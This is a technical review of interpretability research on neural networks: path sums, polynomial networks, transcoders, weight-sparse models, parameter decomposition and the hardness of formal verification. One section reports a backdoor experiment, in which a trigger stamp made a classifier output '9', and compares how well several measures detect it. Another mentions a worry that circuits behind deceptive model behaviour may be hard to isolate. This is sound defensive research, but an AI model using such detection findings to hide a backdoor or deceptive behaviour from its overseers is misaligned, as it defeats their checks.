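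The table is enough to predict the network's output for any input, but it does not show which paths an entry comes from. A researcher who wants to know how the network arrives at a score still has to look at individual paths.

### Why nonlinear steps block the sum

With a nonlinear function $f_l$ in place of each matrix, two layers compute

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

The last term contains two paths, one that skips the first layer and one that uses it, and in general we cannot separate them. For example, if $f_2(z) = \text{ReLU}(z - 1.5)$ and both $x$ and $f_1(x)$ are 1, the second layer outputs 0.5. With only one of those inputs, it would output 0.

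Each path's contribution to the 0.5 depends on the rule we choose. Since the neuron is on, we could replace it with its linear form for this input, $z - 1.5$. Each path then contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1.5. We could also divide the 0.5 in proportion to the two inputs, which gives each path 0.25. Neither answer applies to an input for which the neuron is off. A path through an MLP layer therefore has no definite contribution until a researcher picks an input and a way to linearize the layer there.

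Chen, Xu and colleagues try to define paths for all inputs at once. They replace each nonlinear step with Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function near a chosen point. They use the outputs of the earlier paths as these points. In the example, this means approximating $f_2$ once around $x$ and once around $f_1(x)$, then taking a weighted average of the two approximations. The original network equals the sum of the resulting paths plus a remainder.

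For short paths, they can calculate the result for every token in the vocabulary without using any text, and they use this to extract tables of likely word pairs from GPT, Llama and OLMo models. Such a table describes a path exactly, but it describes the model well only if the remainder is small. More detailed polynomials do not necessarily shrink the remainder. In the example, $f_2$ is zero around both points, so the paths through it contribute nothing and the remainder is the full 0.5. In some of their experiments, the remainder was small, and the scores from the paths pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own.

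### Stacked bilinear layers

Bilinear layers avoid this problem because their outputs are exact quadratic functions, and a quadratic function of a quadratic function is still a polynomial. The price is that the degree doubles with every layer. If a layer turns $x$ into $x + x^2$, two layers give

$$(x + x^2) + (x + x^2)^2 = x + 2x^2 + 2x^3 + x^4 ,$$

and a third raises the degree to 8. In general, $L$ layers give a degree of up to $2^L$, which is 4,096 for twelve layers.

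With many inputs, such a polynomial has too many terms to write out. For 256 inputs and three layers, each output has about $5\times10^{14}$ possible terms. For 768 inputs and twelve layers, the number of terms has about 920 digits. Attention makes the growth faster. The bilinear version of attention that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use has degree 5, so twelve layers of attention and MLP could reach a degree of $10^{12}$.

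The network itself remains small, because the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of layers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to simplify a deep polynomial without expanding it. For each connection between layers, the method calculates which directions matter most to the whole network's function and removes the rest. The calculation uses only the weights and bounds how much the network's coefficients change.

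Dooms and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer bilinear classifier of street-number images that was about 85% accurate. Removing about 70% of its internal dimensions did not reduce accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the remaining weight (measured by the norm) belonged to interactions with a constant input. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly added up patterns from the image. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels with ordinary matrix products and obtain recognisable digits.

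A standard decomposition did not reveal this structure. By one measure, the network's four connections each effectively used between 83 and 229 directions under that decomposition, compared with 2 to 13 under the new method. Paths that look complicated when a researcher studies the layers separately can therefore be simple when the researcher considers them together.

This example is easy, however, because most of the network's depth was unnecessary. A network with a single bilinear layer already reached 83.8% on the same task, and the second and third layers added only 1.6 percentage points. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions across layers that will be harder to interpret.

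### Comparing two deep polynomials

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a similar shortcut for the similarity score described earlier, which compares the functions of two networks. Suppose a layer computes $P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$, where the rows of $W$ and $V$ are the neurons' reading vectors and the columns of $P$ are their output vectors. For two networks $A$ and $B$, the calculation starts with $G_0 = I$ and repeats one step for each layer $i$, using that layer's matrices:

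$$G_i = P_A\Big[(W_A G_{i-1} W_B^{\top})\odot(V_A G_{i-1} V_B^{\top}) + (W_A G_{i-1} V_B^{\top})\odot(V_A G_{i-1} W_B^{\top})\Big]P_B^{\top} .$$

Each entry of $G_i$ measures the overlap between one of $A$'s internal polynomials after layer $i$ and one of $B$'s. There are two terms in the brackets because two neurons' pairs of reading vectors can match up in two ways. The diagonal entries of the last $G$ add up to the overlap of the complete networks, $\langle A, B\rangle$, and the score is

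$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle\,\langle B,B\rangle}} .$$

Every step takes only a few matrix multiplications, however high the degree has become. (Another version adds terms that make the score match the networks' average behaviour on Gaussian inputs.)

Let network $A$ have one neuron that multiplies $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1-x_2$, and let network $B$ have two neurons that compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and subtract the second from the first. The networks share no neurons. Their overlap $\langle A,B\rangle$ is 4, as is each network's overlap with itself, so their score is 1 and they compute the same function. Network $A$ scores $2/\sqrt{4\times2} \approx 0.71$ against a network that computes only $x_1^2$.

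With more than one layer, a score of 1 from this recursion is still conclusive, but a low score does not prove that two networks differ. One network could compute $x_1x_2$ in its first layer and square it in the second. Another could compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiply them in the second. Both give $x_1^2x_2^2$, but their first layers do not overlap, so the score is 0. Recognising the match would require rearranging factors across layers, which would destroy the layered structure that keeps the calculation small.

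The backdoor experiment tested how well the score detects a hidden change. After the further training, 96% of images stamped with the black diamond came out as "9", while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared saved versions of the classifier from before and after the backdoor. They took the average similarity between versions from the same side and subtracted the average similarity between versions from opposite sides, so a larger number means a clearer separation:

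| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole functions, by tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Functions for the output "9" only, by tensor similarity | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images stamped with the trigger works best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity, applied to one output at a time, showed which digit the attack had affected, but it needed versions of the classifier from before the attack for comparison. The classifier had only one bilinear layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about depth.

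A second experiment used a language model with two bilinear attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Each layer has degree 5, so the model has degree up to 25. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them. The other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

The method can show that two networks match, but not what either computes. A researcher could write a proposed explanation as a small polynomial network and use the score to test it without choosing any inputs, but would still have to come up with the explanation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying the components responsible.

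In 2026, one of the project's two senior researchers reported that they could not interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small. They found even a single language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very hard to reverse-engineer in such models. This is one person's experience and does not show that interpreting these models is impossible. But the models have no activation functions, and every quantity in them can be analyzed with exact algebra, so removing the nonlinear functions is evidently not enough to make a network readable.

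### Whether short paths carry most of the effect

A researcher could ignore most paths if the long ones contributed little, which happens when each layer makes only a small change to its input. If each layer of a twelve-layer linear network multiplies a single number by 0.1 and adds the result back to that number, the network multiplies its input by $1.1^{12} \approx 3.14$. Only 299 of the 4,096 paths use three layers or fewer, but they supply 3.08 of the 3.14, or 98%. If each layer multiplied by 1 instead of 0.1, the same 299 paths would supply only 7% of the total.

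The best-known evidence that real networks are like this is in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). The paper studies an image classifier with 54 modules, each of which adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. Deleting a single module removes half of the $2^{54}$ paths, but for most modules this did not noticeably change accuracy. In an older kind of network without skipping paths, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

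Veit and colleagues then measured how strongly the training signal (the gradient) passes back along paths of different lengths. The signal weakened roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. Most paths go through 19 to 35 modules, but almost all of the signal came from paths through 5 to 17, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at each step, which made the typical path about as short as those that carried most of the signal. Its error rate was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%.

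These results are of limited help in reading weights, because even 0.45% of $2^{54}$ is about 80 trillion paths. In addition, the measurements are of the signal that reaches the first layer during training, not of each path's contribution to the output.

The evidence for language models is newer but indirect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream and confirmed that the stream's length grows rapidly, as mentioned earlier. When a layer's output is small compared with the stream, most of what the next layer reads has skipped that layer, as in the example with 0.1. But many layers in the first half of the model tend to erase part of what is already in the stream. A path through such a layer partly cancels the path that skips it, so ignoring either one would give a wrong total.

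For transformers without MLP layers, researchers can directly measure how much paths of each length affect the loss. They run the model once and save its attention patterns. They then run it again with those patterns frozen, saving each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path remains. In each later run, every head adds the output it saved in the previous run, which allows paths through one more head. In a two-layer model, paths through two heads barely affected the loss. Yet the same model contained induction heads, whose attention patterns depend on an earlier head's output. The frozen patterns already include that influence, so the method counts this two-step computation as a path through one head. A path that this method counts as short can therefore depend on a longer chain of computation that determines the attention patterns.

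### Summing paths on a single prompt

The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* contain too many paths to list, even though each graph describes only one prompt. Its method for adding them up resembles the matrix product for linear networks. Put the strengths of all direct connections into a matrix $A$, take their absolute values, and scale them so that the connections into each feature or output add up to 1. The entries of $A^2$ then give the combined strength of all paths with two connections, those of $A^3$ the paths with three, and so on. The total is

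$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

so a single matrix inverse covers paths of every length.

Suppose a feature gets half of its input from each of two tokens, and an output gets 0.6 of its input from that feature and 0.4 directly from the first token. The first token's total influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the second token's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

*Circuit Tracing* uses these totals to decide which parts of a graph to keep. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and to 0.58 with 27.

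The researchers checked the totals by switching off features in the original model and measuring how other features changed. The predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Because the method uses absolute values, it hides cancellation. In the tiny language model, for example, the two routes from a token's position to the newline feature almost cancel, but the method would count both as influence.

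### Shorter paths through cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers at once, also reduce the number of paths. *Circuit Tracing* compared them with ordinary single-layer transcoders, using 10 million features of each kind. The average path from a token to the output, weighted by influence, had 2.3 connections with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones.

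Much of the difference comes from features that repeat from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read. It also makes the graph more complete, because a long chain breaks if the transcoder misses even one link. With the cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence could be traced from the tokens to the output through features alone, compared with 37% for the ordinary ones.

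The shorter description may leave out steps that the model takes. In the same example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents how the model works.

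We know the true steps in the small model of logical operations mentioned earlier because researchers set its weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer tests each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 input combinations without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer.

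The difference matters on inputs outside the 16. For inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the original first layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same two functions of $c$ and $d$. The second layer adds these four numbers, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. We can build a one-step substitute from $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and three similar features for the other correct cases. The two versions agree on all 16 inputs, but at (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) the original outputs 1 and the substitute outputs 0.

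Training favours such shortcuts. The penalty on activity in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. Four vectors of length 1 written to four different layers combine like perpendicular vectors, so their combined length is 2. One early feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs roughly half the penalty of four separate features. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as the later layers, while ordinary transcoders had about the same number in every layer.

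Nobody knows GPT-2's true steps, so this pattern does not prove that the transcoder skips any of them. Some behaviours may be shallow lookups to which the ordinary transcoders add extra steps. In a large model, a lookup table may need too many entries to replace a multi-step computation. Shorter paths are easier to read, but researchers need to check them against the original model before treating them as its mechanism.

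### Listing only the strongest paths

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) lists paths through the original model, without using substitute components. Its method, UNPACK, runs the model once and starts from each component's contribution to the score of a chosen token. It then works backwards, dividing each contribution among the earlier components that produced it, until it reaches the input tokens. Contributions keep their signs, so a path can lower the token's score. Unlike methods that freeze attention patterns, UNPACK also follows the influences that determine where a head attends.

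UNPACK was tested on completing a sentence with the right person's name, a task for which earlier research had identified the main attention heads in GPT-2 small. It recovered three known types of connection between heads in at least 95% of tests. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it also found the expected difference between the first and second mentions of the repeated name.

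The results depend on the rule for dividing contributions, as in the example where two paths shared an output of 0.5. In GPT-2 small, versions that followed all three inputs of an attention head (queries, keys and values) gave the correct name the most credit on 51% to 97% of prompts, while versions that followed only the keys did so on 1% to 21%.

UNPACK makes the list manageable by dropping contributions below a threshold and storing at most 2,000 paths for each starting component. Chen, van Stein and Plaat warn that this may miss weak but relevant paths, particularly in deeper models. Their rankings can also overrate MLP layers and early heads, whose totals can be large just because they lie on many paths. All their tests use one task, with short prompts and an already known mechanism.

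## Networks built or rewritten so that few weights matter

UNPACK lists a network's strongest paths without changing its weights. Researchers have also tried to undo superposition by changing the weights so that there is less to read. One strategy is to train a network with most of its weights at zero. The other is to rewrite an existing network's weights as a sum of simple components, few of which matter on any one input.

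### Training with most weights at zero

When Gao and colleagues trained the sparse Python models described earlier, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and set the others to zero. The share of nonzero weights started at 100% and fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Training a network with most of its weights fixed at zero discourages superposition. In an ordinary network, a feature's direction can spread over hundreds of coordinates of the residual stream, because each neuron has a weight for every coordinate. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can take input from only a few coordinates, so training favours storing each concept in one coordinate or a handful. Researchers can then interpret single coordinates and neurons directly, without a transcoder that might work differently from the original network.

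Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm partly because its gain only multiplies the weights when merged into them, so zeros stay zero. Merging LayerNorm's mean subtraction would fill in the zeros, turning a column (3, 0, 0) into (2, −1, −1). They left one part of the model dense, a table that scores every possible next token given the current one. This table is as easy to read as the table of a model with no layers, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

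To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. When a sparse and a dense model predicted ordinary code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

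One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

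The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, few enough that Gao and colleagues think a researcher could understand the circuit without any task data. They are less hopeful about the bracket-counting circuit, where six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. For manual study, they chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

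A zero weight shows only that one component never sends anything directly to another, whatever the input. The effect of the nonzero weights still depends on the activation function, the attention patterns and the normalization scale. The models also add a new input-dependent step. At many points they keep only the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero, so whether a value is kept depends on the values beside it. Two components with no weight between them can therefore still affect each other through this selection or through the normalization scale.

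### Small circuits that misdescribe a model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show how the models worked.

In one test, the circuit had to follow a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to learn: after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible task of predicting "he" or "she" took a circuit of about 10 nodes. In that circuit, an attention head attended evenly to all tokens, whereas in the complete model it attended strongly to the name.

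Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been matching the first name. Out of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced a circuit that relied on the second name and failed when both names had the same gender.

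Normalization explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalization layer divides by a smaller number. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. Ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct word, and other nodes add 20 in the perpendicular direction. The normalization scale is 15.8, so the normalized value in the correct direction is 10/15.8, or 0.63. A circuit that keeps only one of the ten nodes has a scale of 0.71 and a normalized value of 1.41, so it looks more than sufficient even though it contains a tenth of the evidence for the correct word.

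When Drori held the scales at the original model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This made them generalise better in one model and worse in another.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues freeze them at their average values. Drori thinks freezing them may give more faithful circuits, but with that method the circuit for choosing a pronoun needed about 100 nodes.

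Gao and colleagues did check their circuits against the complete model. Deleting a circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, and they used the bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict that the model would fail on long lists. Drori's criticism applies more strongly to the 16-fold difference in size, because a small circuit counts in that comparison even if its nodes do something else in the complete model.

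### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) take a single nonzero weight from an MLP layer and ask when it matters across all the text a model normally sees, rather than on a chosen task.

They first set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing these tokens and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common. One function, for instance, returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

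To score a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the complete model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ is true. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A second quantity, the inverse, is the same calculation with the weight present only where $f$ is false. The score of $f$ is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. The weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75.

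Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where $f$ is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where $f$ is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the weight passes. A function that is always true would score 1 without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject functions that are true for more than half of all tokens.

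They then tested each chosen function on new text from the same source. The strictest test required the average score over ten new samples to be reliably high:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
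| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match the last column. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss pass. Some passing weights are more informative than the neuron they belong to. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the functions for its nine input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

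The pass rates may be too low, because the functions mostly test one token or its immediate neighbours and cannot easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". But passing means only that a researcher knows when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even this holds only on average, since all the tests use ordinary text and code.

### Sparse substitutes for dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser improves its interpretability but worsens its predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect anyone to build the most capable models this way.

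The researchers therefore also tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart of an existing dense one. Learned maps called bridges translate each model's internal vectors into the other's before every layer. In a four-layer pair, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These tests show that the two models have matching representations of a concept, but not that they process it the same way.

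*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a substitute made of transcoder features. Its learned mask on the virtual weights is the same for every input, so two features are either always connected or never connected. The mask can keep negative weights that stop a feature from activating. Filters based on which features are active together miss these weights. Each feature receives input only from the earlier features connected to it, so errors build up from layer to layer. In Pythia-70M, allowing more connections lowered the error, but the error remained high even with every connection allowed.

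Drori, who also developed this method, did not see the results as evidence for or against it. The mask has an entry for every pair of features, so it takes too much memory in large models without further shortcuts. The transcoders also use attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model. Any interpretation of their connections therefore depends on those patterns and scales, and it applies to a substitute that may do in one step what the original model does in several.

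### Rewriting weights as a sum of components

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and looks for a better way to divide its weights. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

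Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, which keeps $\Delta$ small, and so that as few of them as possible are necessary on any one input. Each component should also be simple. The form $u_c v_c^{\top}$ partly ensures this, and recent versions of the method penalise components that are necessary too often, which discourages a component from combining unrelated tasks.

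A small example shows how this selects one decomposition over another. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1), and consider two ways to divide the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

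Both sums are exact. If we divide the matrix by coordinates, every input needs both components. If we divide it along the diagonals, the input (1, 1) needs only the component whose entries are all 1, because the other component maps it to zero. The input (1, −1) needs only the other component. The method therefore divides the matrix along the diagonals. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, it would divide the same matrix by coordinates.

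The components therefore describe the network's actual weights rather than a substitute, but the weights alone do not determine them. Which components are necessary also varies from token to token, so an explanation that uses only the necessary ones is conditional on the token.

### Testing components by removing them

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It estimated how much each component contributed to an output, but needed too much computing power and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computing power needed and replaced the estimates with a direct test. A separate neural network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is for a given input. Training then removes random portions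 of the components predicted to be unnecessary and penalises any change in the output.

Random removal can miss components that cancel one another. Suppose 100 components are judged unnecessary, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Multiplying each contribution by a separate random number between 0 and 1 typically leaves a total within about 0.3 of zero, while removing only the negative contributions leaves a total of +5.

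*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same remedy for pruned circuits in a reply to Drori, arguing that someone who can remove many nodes from a large network can find a set whose effects cancel in a way that gives the right answer. Such a circuit fails if an adversary chooses which of the removed nodes to put back.

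Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 components that were ever in use. On average, 205 of them were necessary at each token. The table shows the loss of several versions of the model, all but the first without the leftover $\Delta$:

| Version of the model | Loss |
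|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Random portions of unnecessary components removed | 2.84 |
| All components with zero predicted importance removed | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the necessary components leave out a substantial part of what it learned. The description also fails when an adversary searches long enough for damaging removals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers do not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, since an adversary with enough freedom can also exploit noise to break a correct description. This is still a serious gap for a claim about every input, because components that look unnecessary can have large effects in some combinations.

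The decomposition found structure that earlier methods had missed. One query component and one key component work together across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component weakened this attention. The researchers identified the pair mostly from the weights, by calculating how strongly the two components interact at each distance between tokens. The only information they took from text was the usual sign of each component's activation.

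Another query component responds strongly to most verbs like "is" and "seems", but it is usually necessary only after words such as "it" or "there", because a matching key component responds only then. Its weights show which verbs it responds to, but its importance depends on the other tokens in the text.

The method relies on components being unnecessary most of the time. In the discussion of *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on many tokens. Another participant conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token.

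### Larger models and a looser link to the weights

The announcement of the adversarial method described it as more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got much weaker results when they applied it to one matrix in each of three larger models. They tested interpretability by showing a language model four passages that activate a component and one that activates a different component. The table shows how often it picked out the odd passage, where guessing gives 0.20:

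| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Transcoder | Activation-grounded decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The last column shows their own method. It learns features from the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one component, which is on exactly when the feature is active. The active components, about 32 per token, must reproduce the output of the weight matrix. Training can therefore correct errors at the matrix instead of through all the later layers. The comparison covers only one matrix per model, and the adversarial method may work better with settings its developers choose. In those developers' tests on the smaller model, the adversarial method's components were about as interpretable as transcoder features.

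Cao and colleagues also deleted components from the original weights. In Qwen-3-8B, they chose the components that most affected one feature, as measured by a separately trained sparse autoencoder. Deleting these produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as deleting random components did. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

They then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they found components that matched the known roles of several attention heads, and deleting one pair largely suppressed the attention pattern of one of those heads. (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) compares a different method with transcoders on a single matrix of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B.)

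Despite these gains, the activation-grounded method offers a weaker guarantee because it does not require its components to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues tested that requirement on the other methods and left it out because its effects were mixed or negative. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula. Their components therefore face the same objection as transcoder features, that they may reproduce the network's outputs on ordinary text by a different mechanism from the network's own. The deletion experiments provide some evidence against this, but they also use ordinary text.

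The network that predicts which components are necessary also needs to be explained. To decompose all of GPT-2 small with the adversarial method, Cao and colleagues specify a predictor with eight transformer blocks. Its dimensions imply about 400 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small has.

Decomposition does not remove interference either. Thousands of components read from and write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. To find out which components work together, Cao and colleagues multiply the virtual weight $u_c \cdot v_{c'}$ by the earlier component's average contribution on tokens where the later one is on. This is almost the same calculation as expected residual attribution (ERA), so it too supports only claims about average behavior.

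## What it costs to prove a claim for every input

Researchers judge pruned circuits, transcoders and decomposed weights on sample text, but such tests can't prove a claim for every input. Computer scientists have studied how hard these claims are to prove in general, and a few researchers have proved some for small or specially built transformers.

### Checking a property of a ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies properties expressed as linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. A typical question is whether any input in a given range produces an output above some limit. If none does, the limit holds for every input in the range.

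This question is easy to answer for one neuron but hard for many, because each added neuron can double the number of activation patterns. Within any one pattern the network is linear, so the question becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For example, the output of the earlier layer $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can't exceed 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, because it never exceeds 0 in two of the layer's four patterns or 2 in the other two. But a network with 300 neurons could have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

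Katz and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that always found answers quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can test a condition:

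$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c).$$

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. For "not $a$", the network uses $1-a$. For a puzzle with 50 conditions, the network adds up 50 such results, and the total reaches 50 only for a solution. A fast method for checking networks would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs some gaps in this proof and shows that the problem remains just as hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

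*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that, for certain classes of transformer encoders, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an input with a given property exists. The question becomes decidable when the numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real computers, but deciding it can still take a very large amount of computation.

### What hardness implies about trained networks

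NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It implies that no method is fast for every network, unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, but a particular trained network may still be easy to check. The hard networks in the proof encode hard puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them, though the results give no reason to expect trained networks to be easy. Most complexity theorists also believe that some true claims about all inputs have no short proof, in which case a better search method would not help.

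Results on small networks are fairly encouraging. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property requires a certain score to stay within a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case distinctions in total, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ ways to set one network's neurons on or off. Often, once the program had fixed the states of about 10% of the neurons, the rest followed. For another property, it found an input on which a network gave inconsistent advice.

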